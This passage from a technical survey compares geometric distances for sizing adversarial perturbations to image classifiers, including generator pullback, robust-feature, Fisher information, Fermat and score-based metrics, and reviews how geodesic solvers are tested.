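To test whether the resulting distance is more useful than latent distance, Arvanitidis and colleagues clustered handwritten digits using the same method with each distance. They trained a separate VAE on each of three sets of MNIST digits, with 1,000 images per digit. The scores below are F-measures, which are 100 per cent when the clusters match the digits exactly.

| Digits | Latent distance | Geodesic distance |
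|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

Geodesic distance separated different digits much better. The experiment did not test each of the metric's two terms on its own, so the improvement could come mostly from the large distances the metric assigns to paths that cross between clusters.

### When straight latent lines are almost the shortest paths

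Shao and colleagues used only the first term of the metric. They first trained a VAE on 50,000 points from a saddle-shaped surface in three dimensions. The shortest path they found between two distant points was about 35 per cent shorter than the path traced by a straight line in the latent space. They then trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on photographs of celebrity faces (CelebA) and of house numbers (SVHN). The computed geodesics were still shorter than the paths traced by straight latent lines, but by much less, and the images along the two paths looked similar.

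They also computed the geodesic distances between 400 faces and tested whether points in a flat space could have the same distances. Negative eigenvalues in this test mean that no such points exist. The test gave some negative eigenvalues, but they were very small compared with the positive ones, which suggests that the surface has little intrinsic curvature.

Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They grouped images by content and calculated 1 minus the share of all squared distances that fell within groups, so a higher score means that similar images are closer together. If every pair of images were equally far apart, the score would be 0.752 for the four groups of 100 faces from CelebA and 0.902 for the ten groups of 50 digits from SVHN. Geodesic distance scored 0.778 on CelebA, against 0.764 for latent distance, and 0.9025 on SVHN, against 0.9021. On SVHN, neither distance scored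 noticeably higher than equal distances would.

A surface can also have no intrinsic curvature while its straight latent lines are far from the shortest paths. The trough above has no intrinsic curvature, since we could flatten it without stretching it. In the original coordinates, the straight latent line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 0.7 per cent longer than the shortest path. After relabelling z₁ as u³, the straight line between the same two points in the new coordinates is 12 per cent longer than the shortest path. Directly comparing path lengths therefore gives better evidence for using straight lines than the eigenvalues do.

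Even where a straight latent line follows the shortest path, its latent length is not the geodesic distance. The straight line from z₁ = −1 to 1 follows the shortest path across the trough, but its length is 2 in latent space and 2.96 in pixel space. In such a model, an evaluator doesn't need to search for the path but still has to measure its length in pixel space.

Shao and colleagues tested one type of network on two datasets, and say that other architectures may show more curvature. Their result is also consistent with the clustering experiment, because a straight line can be nearly the shortest path under the metric of the mean image but far from the shortest once the variance term lengthens paths through empty regions.

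### How a generator joins separate classes

The latent space of a standard generator is connected, so a continuous path joins any two codes. Since the generator is continuous, it maps that path to a continuous path of images. Every pair of generated images is therefore a finite distance apart, even if no real images lie between their classes.

Suppose two classes are 0.3 apart in pixel space and the generator stretches latent distances by at most a factor of 10. Any latent path between the classes must then include a section at least 0.03 long that maps to images in the gap. If the latent space has a single normally distributed coordinate, an interval exactly 0.03 wide contains at most 1.2 per cent of random codes. Almost all random samples can therefore look like real images even though the generator also produces images that connect the classes across the gap.

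The bridge changes the threat model, because an attacker with a large enough budget can now cross from one class to another. The length of the crossing depends on how the network happened to fill the gap between them. Images on the bridge may have no true label, in which case a classifier's answers there are neither right nor wrong. A variance term can make the crossing longer, but its length stays finite.

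Training one generator for each class removes the bridges between classes, but if a class has two separate pieces, its generator still creates a bridge between them. This bridge makes every distance finite, so Dohmatob's theorem can apply to the generated images if the generator's stretching is limited. The theorem then describes the generator's distribution, which includes the bridge, and may not describe the real class.

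### Measuring steps with an encoder or a feature network

All the distances so far measure steps in pixel space. We can instead pass the image through a second network h and measure how much its output changes. A small change v in the image then has squared length vᵀJ_hᵀJ_h v, where J_h is the Jacobian of h. To measure a path of generated images, we combine the two Jacobians:

G(z) = J_gᵀ J_hᵀ J_h J_g

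In the simplest case, h is a fixed linear map L. Gruffaz and Sassen explain that learning a constant metric LᵀL is equivalent to transforming the inputs by L and using ordinary distance.

If h is the encoder of a VAE, this measures the size of a perturbation by how far the latent code moves. The measurement takes little compute and gives a finite size whether or not the perturbed image lies on the manifold. But the size is in latent units, so relabelling the codes changes it. The measure also assigns zero length to small steps in most pixel-space directions. The encoder that Shao and colleagues used for faces reduced 12,288 pixel values to 32 latent numbers, so there were at least 12,256 independent directions of this kind at any image. They used the encoder only to speed up the search for a path, and measured the path's length in pixel space.

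The hidden layers of an image classifier are a common alternative, because distances between their activations often match human judgements better than pixel distances do. However, these features share the classifier's sensitivity to small perturbations. Suppose a network has two features, a and 100b, where a describes the shape of an animal's ears and b is a texture too faint to see. Changing b by 0.01 then has the same length as changing a by 1. An invisible attack on the texture would count as a large perturbation, and a limit on feature distance might exclude it. Conversely, a visible change that does not affect the features has length zero.

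### Robust perceptual geodesics

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, replace the standard feature network with a robust one, a network made resistant to adversarial perturbations. Their metric on images adds up the pullbacks from several of its layers:

G_R(x) = Σₖ (1/Nₖ) JₖᵀJₖ

Here Jₖ is the Jacobian of layer k. Nₖ is the number of activations in that layer and is included so that large layers do not dominate. G_R is then pulled back to the latent space of StyleGAN2 or StyleGAN3, two high-quality image generators.

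The method is meant to explain a classifier's decisions with counterfactuals, which are altered images that show what would have to change for the classifier to give another answer. Adversarial examples solve the same formal problem, so the method has to find a change people would recognise as meaningful. It starts with a path from the original image to a real image of the target class and adjusts the intermediate images to make the path a geodesic. It then lets the endpoint move and pulls it towards the original while keeping the target label.

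Zaher and colleagues used animal photographs from AFHQ, human faces from FFHQ and plant leaves from PlantVillage. They first compared paths under four metrics. Straight latent lines passed through deformed and ambiguous images, and the pixel metric produced blends of the two endpoints. Features from a standard ResNet-50 gave more coherent images but still caused fading and sudden changes. Features from a robust ResNet-50 gave the smoothest paths.

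They then compared their method with four others. REVISE penalises the pixel distance from the original, and VSGD follows the classifier's gradient in latent space with no distance term. RSGD corrects that gradient with the pullback of the pixel metric, and RSGD-C uses the pullback of a metric on the classifier's features instead. The table gives the average distance between the original and altered animal photographs, and the share of images whose label changed.

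| Method | L2 distance | Standard-feature distance | Robust-feature distance | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 | 98% |
| VSGD | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 | 92% |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 94% |
| Robust geodesics | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 95% |

REVISE made the smallest changes in L2 distance, on the faces and leaves as well as the animals, but some of the largest in robust-feature distance. Which method makes the smallest change therefore depends on the metric. Zaher and colleagues measured the feature distances with different networks, to avoid scoring their method with the network it had optimised. But a second robust network is likely to share many features with the first, so their method probably keeps some advantage.

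Zaher and colleagues calculated the feature distances in the table by measuring the whole difference between the two images with the metric at the original image, rather than by adding up lengths along a path. This treats the features as if they changed at a constant rate from a cat to a dog. For a large change, the result can differ a lot from the length of the geodesic that the method computed.

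The formula suggests that the robust metric makes steps short in brittle directions, those in which small changes fool ordinary classifiers. A robust network responds weakly to such changes, so Jₖv should be small. Zaher and colleagues say the opposite, that the metric penalises these directions. Much of their method's success may instead come from starting at a real image of the target class, which the other methods did not do. Short steps in brittle directions would be an advantage for measuring adversarial perturbations, because a classifier that an invisible change can fool should get a low robustness score. However, the robust-feature distances for REVISE are large, although the experimenters describe its results as adversarial. This does not fit this reading of the formula, so we should check the metric on known invisible perturbations before relying on it.

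### The classifier's Fisher information metric

We can also take the metric from the classifier under attack. If it gives class i the probability pᵢ, and gᵢ is the gradient of log pᵢ with respect to the pixels, the Fisher information matrix is

F(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

For a small change η to the image, the relative entropy between the classifier's probabilities before and after is about ½ ηᵀFη. The Fisher length of a step therefore measures the change in the classifier's output rather than in the image.

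With two classes, the Fisher length of a path depends only on the probability p of the first class, and each small change dp adds |dp|/√(p(1 − p)). If p falls steadily from 0.99 to 0.5, the length is 1.37. This is the distance to the decision boundary whether the attacker has to change the image by an L2 distance of 0.01 or 10. The Fisher distance to the boundary therefore cannot show which of two equally confident classifiers is more robust.

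The metric is also degenerate, meaning that some steps have length zero. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, note that its rank is always less than the number of classes. This is because the probabilities add up to 1, which makes the weighted gradients pᵢgᵢ add up to zero. For MNIST, with 10 classes and 784 pixel values, at least 775 independent directions at each image have length zero. These directions can form surfaces on which the classifier's output is constant, and two very different images on the same surface are then a distance of zero apart. Restricting the metric to a generator with 32 latent dimensions still leaves at least 23 independent zero-length directions.

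The Fisher metric is better suited to finding attacks. In *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) looked for the change of fixed L2 size that moves the output furthest. To a second-order approximation, this change lies along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, so their attack takes one step along that eigenvector, in whichever direction raises the loss. They compared this attack with a step along the gradient of the loss and searched for the smallest L2 norm that fooled the network.

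| Dataset | Gradient: mean L2 norm | Fisher: mean L2 norm | Gradient: images fooled | Fisher: images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The improvement was 15 per cent on MNIST but only about 2 per cent on ImageNet. Larger eigenvalues were associated with smaller perturbations across 800 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the largest eigenvalue indicates where a classifier is vulnerable.

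Zhao and colleagues also trained a detector on the 20 largest eigenvalues at each input. Its AUC for distinguishing adversarial from other images was 93 to 99 per cent on MNIST and 80 to 99 per cent on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. Chance is 50 per cent. They did not test the detector against an attacker who tried to evade it.

Tron and colleagues add a second step to the attack. After spending part of the L2 budget on the first step, they recompute F at the new point and choose a new direction. The resulting path follows a Fisher geodesic more closely than a straight line does. On a toy problem with two inputs, the second step raised the share of fooled points by about half a percentage point overall, and by almost one point in the region where the direction of attack turns most sharply. It also helped on MNIST, most at intermediate budgets. However, recomputing the direction partway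 can help any gradient-based attack, so the gain alone does not show that the Fisher geometry is responsible.

Both attacks limit the perturbation by L2 distance and maximise Fisher distance. The geodesic threat model instead uses its metric to limit the perturbation. Using the Fisher metric for that limit would favour the wrong classifiers. Fisher lengths are short for a classifier whose output changes slowly, so a fixed Fisher budget would let an attacker change its images more.

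Naddeo, Bouaynaya and Shterenberg, in *An Information Geometric Perspective to Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, emphasise that the matrix F is valid only for one trained model, and their defence relies on this. They apply a fixed rotation of pixel space to every image before training. This is meant to preserve the eigenvalues of F but rotate its eigenvectors, so that an attacker who computes the direction from another model gets the wrong one. If the metric changes with the classifier, evaluators cannot use it as a common scale for comparing classifiers.

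### Choosing between them

The main advantage of the pixel pullback is that L2 certificates also hold for geodesic balls of the same radius. This remains true with the variance term added, because the term can only lengthen steps. The term is worth including when paths might cross empty regions, provided that the evaluator reports how the model sets σ there. Neither version corrects the pixel norm's poor match to human perception.

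A robust feature metric is more attractive for measuring how much visible content has changed. It has no general link to L2 certificates, because a large pixel change may leave the features almost unchanged. It also needs a good generator, and Zaher and colleagues trained each of theirs for about 140 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Evaluators comparing several classifiers should use the same generator and feature network for all of them, preferably with a feature network unrelated to any of the classifiers.

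An encoder is useful for quickly estimating distances within a single model, where they all share the same latent units. The Fisher metric is useful for finding the directions in which a classifier is vulnerable, but another metric is needed to measure how large a change in those directions must be to fool it.

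## Metrics taken from the density of the data

A second family of metrics covers the whole ambient space, unlike a generator's pullback metric. These metrics use p(x), the probability density of natural images at x, to make steps short where the density is high and long where it is low. An image off the manifold then has a finite distance from the original without any projection, provided that some path between them has positive density throughout. Such a path exists only if the data contain some noise, because if every image lay exactly on a thin surface, the density would be zero everywhere else.

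### The Fermat distance

In the best-studied density-based distance, a step of L2 length ds at the point x has length p(x)^(−β) ds. The length of a path is therefore

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖γ′(t)‖₂ / p(γ(t))^β dt

The metric matrix is p(x)^(−2β) times the identity, where p is the data density and the evaluator chooses the exponent β. It therefore scales tangent and normal steps at the same point equally. At β = 0, the distance is the ordinary L2 distance.

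The distance under this metric is called the Fermat distance, after Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest path. Just as light bends to shorten its route through glass, where it travels slowly, the shortest path bends to avoid regions of low density. *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching* (Sorrenson, Behrend-Uriarte and colleagues, 2025) traces such metrics to a 2003 paper by Bousquet, Chapelle and Hein on learning from partly labelled data, and cites Groisman, Jonckheere and Sapienza (2022) for the Fermat distance itself.

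The shortest route can depend on the exponent β. Suppose two images lie on either side of a gap 0.2 wide, and the curved route between them along the data has length 6. Let the density be 1 along the data and 0.01 in the gap. The route along the data then has length 6 for any β. At β = 1, the route across the gap has length 0.2/0.01 = 20, so the shortest path follows the data. At β = 0.5, it has length 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the shortest path crosses the gap. The two routes are equally long at about β = 0.74.

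The density also sets the penalty for leaving the manifold, so the evaluator no longer has to choose a constant factor for it. In the earlier example of a circle of radius 1, suppose the density is 1 on the circle and falls off on either side as a bell curve with standard deviation 0.08, the noise level in one of Sorrenson and colleagues' test datasets. At β = 1, a move outward by 0.3 from the circle has length 26.5, more than eight times the length of a path halfway round it. The first 0.2 of the move contributes only 0.9, because the penalty rises steeply with distance from the circle. At β = 0.5 the whole move has length 1.8, so the length still depends heavily on the choice of exponent.

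Steps along the manifold also become longer where images are rare. If an unusual handwriting style has a hundredth of the density of a common one, then at β = 1 the same change to a stroke is 100 times as long in the unusual style. A fixed budget would then allow an attacker much larger changes to common images than to unusual ones. A classifier that is fragile on unusual images could look robust, because the small changes that cause its errors would be measured as large.

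If the density never exceeds p_max, an L2 certificate of radius r also covers all perturbations within a Fermat distance of r / p_max^β.

### A smaller exponent for high-dimensional images

The log density of an image is a sum of contributions from thousands of pixel values, so small differences per value can produce enormous differences in density. Suppose two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values each, have log densities that differ by 300 nats (units of natural logarithm), or about 0.1 per value. Their densities then differ by a factor of e^300, or about 10^130. At β = 1, a step at the less probable image is 10^130 times as long as the same step at the other. Dividing the exponent by 3,072 reduces this factor to e^(300/3,072), or 1.10.

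Sorrenson and colleagues make this correction part of the definition. For two small steps u and v at x, their dimension-adapted metric is

g_x(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / f(p(x))², where f(p) = p^β and β = 1/D

Here ⟨u, v⟩ is the ordinary inner product and D is the dimension of the data. Setting v = u gives the squared length of a step u, so a step of L2 length ds has length ds / p(x)^(1/D) under this metric.

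A standard normal distribution shows why this exponent works. Its density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so a step at x is exp(β‖x‖²/2) times as long as the same step at the centre. Typical samples lie about √D from the centre, where this factor is about exp(βD/2). At β = 1 the factor is 2.7 in two dimensions and about 10^667 in 3,072 dimensions. When the factor is that large, shortest paths between samples turn sharply towards the centre, where there are almost no samples. At β = 1/D the factor is 1.65 in any number of dimensions, and the paths keep the same shape. Sorrenson and colleagues extend the argument to a family of generalised normal distributions and, approximately, to the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution.

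All of these distributions are symmetric about a centre, whereas natural images lie near a thin surface. Suppose that noise of standard deviation s spreads images equally in every direction around such a surface. Moving a distance r away from the surface lowers the log density by r²/(2s²). With β = 1/D, steps there are longer by a factor of

exp( r² / (2s²D) )

The typical L2 norm of the noise is s√D, so the penalty depends on how large the perturbation is compared with ordinary noise. If a perturbation changes each pixel value by 8/255 and is entirely normal to the surface, steps at its far end are 137 times as long as on the surface when s = 0.01, but only 1.7 times as long when s = 0.03. The same perturbation would therefore seem much smaller under a density model fitted to noisier photographs.

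The smaller exponent can also let paths cut across gaps in the data. If the density on the straight line between two images is never more than 300 nats below the density along the data, the line's penalty is at most 10 per cent, so a route along the data that is more than 10 per cent longer than the line can't be the shortest path. Sorrenson and colleagues note that their geodesics are closer to straight lines, and count this as an advantage because it makes computation more stable.

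The metric was tested on normal distributions with up to 25 dimensions and on MNIST. The MNIST test replaced the 784 pixel values with 10 latent numbers from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. It compared the distances from the average of each digit to random examples of the same digit and of other digits. On a logarithmic average, other digits were 7.7 times as far away as the same digit for the 1s, but only 1.6 times for the 8s. The distances varied enough that some 8s could be further from the average 8 than some other digits. Since the autoencoder's latent units are arbitrary, the experiment doesn't show how the metric would behave in pixel space.

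### Metrics from the score

The score, s(x) = ∇ log p(x), is the gradient of the log density, and points in the direction in which images become more probable fastest. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn the score of noised images. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Image Interpolation with Score-Based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models*, use a pretrained diffusion model to define the metric

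G(x) = JᵀJ

where J is the Jacobian of the score. This is a pullback metric with the score in place of a generator. A small step v has length ‖Jv‖₂, which is the amount by which the score changes.

Near the manifold, the score changes quickly as we move off the manifold and slowly as we move along it. Suppose images are spread along a flat surface with a standard deviation of 1 in every tangent direction, and we add noise of standard deviation σ. Under the score-based metric, a tangent step of L2 length 1 has length 1/(1 + σ²), and a normal step of the same L2 length has length 1/σ². For σ = 0.1 these lengths are 0.99 and 100, and for σ = 0.5 they are 0.8 and 4. The penalty for leaving the manifold therefore depends strongly on the noise level.

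Saito and Matsubara found that the metric gave poor results on clean images, where the learned score changes erratically. They suspect the model has memorised individual training images. They therefore transform both images to a noised state, 30 steps into a 50-step noising process, and compute the path there. The transformation is deterministic and nearly reversible, so they can turn the path back into clean images. Their main experiments use Stable Diffusion, which works on the compressed output of an autoencoder, so the metric doesn't measure pixel changes directly.

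Like the Fisher metric, G can be degenerate, because some small steps may leave the score unchanged. In *Be Tangential to Manifold*, Saito and Matsubara (2025) explain that this happens for perfectly clean data on a low-dimensional manifold, and argue that noise prevents it in practice. But noise does not always prevent it. If data are spread evenly round a circle with a little noise added, the density has a ridge, a slightly smaller circle on which the score is zero everywhere. Moving along the ridge does not change the score, so the distance between even opposite points on it is zero.

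Giving tangent steps short lengths helps keep paths near the manifold, but it makes the metric a poor measure of how far an image has moved along it. A perturbation budget in this metric would strictly limit departures from the manifold while allowing large changes of content. In the flat example with σ = 0.1, spreading the images ten times as widely along the surface makes a tangent step with the same pixel change about 100 times shorter in the metric.

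One remedy is to use JᵀJ + κI, where κ is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. Every step is then at least √κ times its L2 length, which rules out zero distances between different points. An L2 certificate of radius r, in the space where the metric is defined, would also cover a geodesic radius of r√κ. Saito and Matsubara tried adding κI and left it out because it hardly affected their interpolations, but it can change distances greatly. On the ridge of the noisy circle, κ = 1 would raise the distance between opposite points from zero to about 3.1.

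A lower bound on the distance between two images takes less computation. The length of a path under JᵀJ is the length of the curve formed by the scores along it, so the distance is at least ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖₂. An evaluator needs to run the network only twice to compute this bound.

Azeglio and Di Bernardo (2025) proposed another metric based on the score s. It adds a multiple of ssᵀ to the identity, so every step keeps at least its L2 length, but only movement along the score gets an extra penalty. The manifold of photographs has thousands of normal directions, so at a given point most ways of leaving it would carry no extra penalty.

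### What the interpolation experiments measured

Saito and Matsubara first tested their metric by generating intermediate images between two given images. On four examples, a network that rates image quality gave the score-based paths 0.716 for realism, against 0.704 for paths along a sphere in the noised space. Four examples are too few to establish such a small difference.

The October paper tested more images and compared the score metric with a density-based one. It argues that density-based paths drift towards regions of high density, where images often lack detail. This is also a problem for measuring perturbations, because blurring a photograph might count as a small change. On a C-shaped distribution in the plane, the standard deviation of the density was 0.070 along score-based paths and 0.107 along density-based paths.

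For photographs, the experimenters used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two collections of images and is lower when the collections are more alike. On animal faces, the FID was 21.0 for score-based paths and 25.8 for density-based ones. They also took three consecutive frames from each of 103 video clips and compared the midpoint of the path between the outer frames with the real middle frame. The table gives the mean squared errors in thousandths.

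| Video clips | Straight line | Density-based path | Score-based path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 12.1 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| People | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

The video test is the strongest of these because it has a correct answer. The straight line may be at a disadvantage, because Saito and Matsubara tuned the text prompt to each pair of images for their own method, using a procedure from the density-based method. The comparison between the two metrics is fairer than the comparison with the straight line.

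The metric was also used to correct guidance, a technique that pushes generated images towards a text prompt and can push them off the manifold. Reducing the part of the push normal to the manifold lowered the FID from 14.3 to 13.8 at a medium guidance strength and from 17.3 to 16.0 at a high one. The match between image and prompt did not change. This suggests that the metric usefully separates tangent from normal directions at individual images.

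In *Walking the Score Manifold*, Tauberschmidt, Moser and colleagues (2026) used the score metric to fill in the states between observations of a changing system. They trained a network to produce approximate geodesics and tested it on simulated chemical reactions, for which they could compute the true intermediate states. The approximate geodesics had a relative L2 error of 0.019, compared with 0.055 for straight lines. They caution that the score alone cannot guarantee the true path.

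They also warn that the matrix G, evaluated at a noised version of a clean image, is not itself a metric on clean images. A small step between clean images may change length and direction when we noise them, so multiplying the clean step by G gives the wrong length. An evaluator should instead transform the whole path to the noised state and measure it there.

This transformation is less reliable for adversarial examples. It starts from the image without noise, and Saito and Matsubara note that models typically learn the score poorly away from the manifold at that noise level. Most adversarial examples lie away from the manifold.

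### Learning the tangent directions directly

Bamberger, Gosztolai and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric Modeling of Distributions*, train a network to learn the geometry itself instead of extracting it from a diffusion model. They add noise of variance ε to a training image x to produce y, and train the network to predict the matrix

(x − y)(x − y)ᵀ / (2ε)

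from y alone. Many different images could have produced the same y, so the best prediction is an average over them. This average shows the directions in which the data vary near y.

Bamberger and colleagues prove that, where the data lie on a smooth manifold, the matrix converges to the projection onto the tangent space as ε shrinks. This projection has eigenvalue 1 in tangent directions and 0 in normal ones, but with the formula as printed, the tangent eigenvalues converge to ½. For data on a line, the points that could have produced y are spread around y with variance ε, which the formula divides by 2ε. The factor of ½ does not affect the directions, but an evaluator who wants to measure lengths needs to double the matrix.

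The projection matrix acts as the inverse of a metric, so normal steps have infinite length. Adding κI before inverting makes their length finite, at 1/√κ times their L2 length. For κ = 0.0001, a normal step becomes 100 times as long, while a tangent step is almost unchanged. This approach is therefore better than the score metric for measuring movement along the manifold, although the evaluator again has to choose the penalty for leaving it.

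The convergence proof covers only points on the manifold. At a distance r from a flat part of the manifold, the average displacement back to the surface adds an eigenvalue of r²/(2ε) in the normal direction. When r exceeds √ε, this eigenvalue is larger than the tangent ones, so the inverted matrix assigns a shorter length to a step in the normal direction than to an equal step along the surface. Bamberger and colleagues also describe a version that removes this term by measuring the spread around a denoised image instead of around y. That version is the better choice for images off the manifold.

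With fewer than 4 million samples from an eight-dimensional sphere in a 64-dimensional space, the network estimated tangent spaces 46 per cent more accurately than a nearest-neighbour method. On MNIST, two of the network's leading directions changed a digit's edges in a way that shifted the digit, which agrees with the transformation manifolds we can describe exactly.

The true tangent space is unknown for photographs, so Bamberger and colleagues perturbed images in directions drawn from the learned matrix and measured how much the features of a standard classifier changed. Smaller changes suggest directions closer to the tangent space. Their method did better than random directions and two score-based alternatives. They gave all perturbations the same L2 norm, so the experiment tested the directions the matrix favours, not the lengths it assigns.

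The method is also fast enough for large images. It processed a 256-by-256-pixel colour face image in 22 milliseconds, while a method that computes the full Jacobian of the score ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Saito and Matsubara avoid most of that computation by comparing scores at neighbouring points on a path. The paths that Bamberger and colleagues generate between images may not reach their target and need not be the shortest, so their lengths can't serve as geodesic distances without further work.

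### Using these metrics to size adversarial perturbations

The experiments in these five papers concern clustering, interpolation, image generation and tangent space estimation. None uses a metric to report the size of an adversarial perturbation or to rank classifiers by robustness.

Good interpolations are only indirect evidence that a metric would work for measuring adversarial perturbations. Multiplying G by a constant changes every distance but leaves the shortest paths, and therefore the interpolated images, unchanged. Interpolation usually joins two natural images that differ visibly, whereas an ordinary adversarial example is very close to the original and displaced from it mostly in a direction normal to the manifold. A more direct test would use a dataset with a known manifold, such as FONTS, and compare the metric's lengths for on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations with the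 true lengths.

Distances from different models are not directly comparable either. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 255 multiplies the dimension-adapted Fermat distance by 255², or 65,025. It divides the score-based distance by 255, because the score measures change in log density per unit of pixel value. Two density models may also assign very different densities to the same image. This hardly affects the lengths of steps near that image at β = 1/D, but can change them enormously at β = 1. Saito and Matsubara repeated their image interpolations with an older version of Stable Diffusion and found similar trends, but they compared image quality, not distances.

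An evaluator can remove constant factors by dividing each distance by a reference distance under the same model, such as the median distance between a test image and a copy shifted by one pixel. The penalty for leaving the manifold can still differ between models. In the flat example, an off-manifold perturbation would seem about 20 times as large at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 0.5, relative to the same shift along the manifold.

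## Computing the shortest path between two images

Once an evaluator has chosen a metric, every pair of images has a definite distance, but only simple cases have a formula for it. In other cases, a program has to search for the shortest path. We assume here that the metric matrix G is known exactly at every point, which leaves out errors from learning G from samples. The path runs through latent codes if the metric comes from a generator, and through pixel values if it comes from a density.

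### Energy instead of length

A program can store a path as N + 1 points, or nodes, x₀ to x_N, joined by N segments. It keeps the first and last nodes fixed and moves the others to shorten the path. Because the nodes can slide along the path without changing its length, they may bunch together and leave one long segment on which the program never evaluates the metric.

Most solvers therefore minimise the path's energy, which is the length integral without the square root:

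E(γ) = ∫₀¹ γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt

Gruffaz and Sassen note that the length is at most √E, and equals √E exactly when the speed under G is constant. The path of least energy is therefore a shortest path travelled at constant speed. For a path with N segments, the energy is approximately

E_N = N Σᵢ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)ᵀ G(xᵢ) (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ), for i from 0 to N − 1

Suppose a path of length 2 has two segments. If each has length 1, the energy is 2 × (1² + 1²) = 4, the square of the path's length. If their lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, the energy is 6.56. Minimising energy therefore also spaces the nodes evenly under the metric.

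For a generator g, we can avoid computing G by replacing each term of the sum with ‖g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ)‖², the squared L2 distance between successive images. *Geodesic Clustering in Deep Generative Models* (2018) uses differences of this kind.

Another option is to minimise length directly, as Saito and Matsubara do for their score-based metric. They add a penalty on the variance of the L2 distances between neighbouring nodes, which stops the nodes collapsing to a single point. The evaluator then has to choose the weight of the penalty.

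### A test case with a known answer

In the half-plane y > 0 with the metric (dx² + dy²)/y², the length of a small step is its ordinary length divided by its height y. This is a Fermat distance with y in place of p^β. The straight line from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) stays at height 1 and has length 2. A path that rises in the middle can be shorter, because dividing by a larger y makes its steps shorter. The geodesic is an arc of the circle of radius √2 around the origin, and its length is arccosh 3, or about 1.763.

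Under this metric, a straight segment of ordinary length ℓ between heights a and b has length ℓ ln(b/a)/(b − a). In a two-segment path through (0, 1.414), each segment has ℓ = 1.082 and contributes 0.906, so the total is 1.811. The table gives the exact lengths of paths whose corners lie on the geodesic, equally spaced under the metric.

| Path | Length |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.000 |
| 2 segments | 1.811 |
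| 4 segments | 1.774 |
| 8 segments | 1.766 |
| Geodesic | 1.763 |

Each doubling of the number of segments cuts the excess to about a quarter. An evaluator should run any solver on this case before using it on images. A result of 1.70 would mean that the solver measures length wrongly, since no path is that short. A result of 1.90 from a path with eight segments would mean that the solver stopped too early.

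Testing a solver on a cylinder of radius 1 can show whether it returns a longer geodesic instead of the shortest one. Two points at the same height and 120 degrees apart have one geodesic of length 2.09 and another of length 4.19 that goes the other way round. The half-plane can't be used for this test, because only one geodesic joins any two points in it.

### Moving the nodes of a path

Gradient descent starts from a simple path, such as a straight line between the latent codes, and repeatedly moves the interior nodes to lower the energy. With the squared image differences above, the gradient for node i is

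2N Jᵢᵀ ( 2g(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ₋₁) − g(zᵢ₊₁) )

The expression in brackets is twice the difference between an image and the average of its two neighbours. *Data Interpolations in Deep Generative Models under Non-Simply-Connected Manifold Topology* (2019) derives a continuous version, which computes the acceleration of the path in image space and maps it back to latent space.

For each of the N − 1 interior nodes, an iteration takes one run of the generator and one product of Jᵀ with a vector. Automatic differentiation computes this product without forming J, using about as much computation as a few runs of the network. A score-based metric takes more computation, because finding the speed at a node already requires one Jacobian product, and computing the gradient requires differentiating through it. Saito and Matsubara used 10 segments and 5,000 iterations, or about 55,000 Jacobian products for one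 pair of images, not counting the gradients.

Plain gradient descent is slow on finely divided paths because each node's update depends only on its neighbours. Corrections spread gradually along the path, and doubling N roughly quadruples the number of iterations. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) reduces the number of unknowns by using a spline, a smooth curve controlled by a few points, and adds a control point whenever the length stops falling. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) represents the path with a small neural network that maps time to a latent code. A curve with too few adjustable parameters can't follow sharp bends, so its length comes out too large.

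*GEORCE* (Rygaard and Hauberg, 2025) treats the steps between nodes as the unknowns. At each iteration, the algorithm holds G and its first derivatives fixed at their values on the current path, which makes the energy a quadratic function of the steps, with a minimum that can be computed exactly. It then moves all or part of the way to that minimum, choosing a distance that reduces the true energy. Rygaard and Hauberg compared GEORCE with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, and BFGS, which estimates second derivatives from successive gradients. The table gives their results for one pair of images in each of three variational autoencoders, with 100 segments on a CPU.

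| Images | BFGS | Adam | GEORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.308 in 1,408 s | 10.331 in 646 s | 10.307 in 68 s |
| SVHN house numbers | over 24 hours | 19.99 in 13,325 s | 19.93 in 882 s |
| CelebA faces | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 42.27 in 2,223 s |

In the cases where Adam finished, its path was less than 0.3 per cent longer than GEORCE's, so GEORCE's main advantage here is speed. The computation per iteration grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, because GEORCE inverts G at every node. That is manageable for latent codes, but a general metric on 3,072 pixel values would need a matrix of 9.4 million entries at each node.

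### Solving the geodesic equation

A geodesic also satisfies a differential equation that gives its acceleration at each point. In the half-plane the equation is

x″ = 2x′y′/y and y″ = (y′² − x′²)/y

For a generator with latent path z(t), it is

JᵀJ z″ = −Jᵀh

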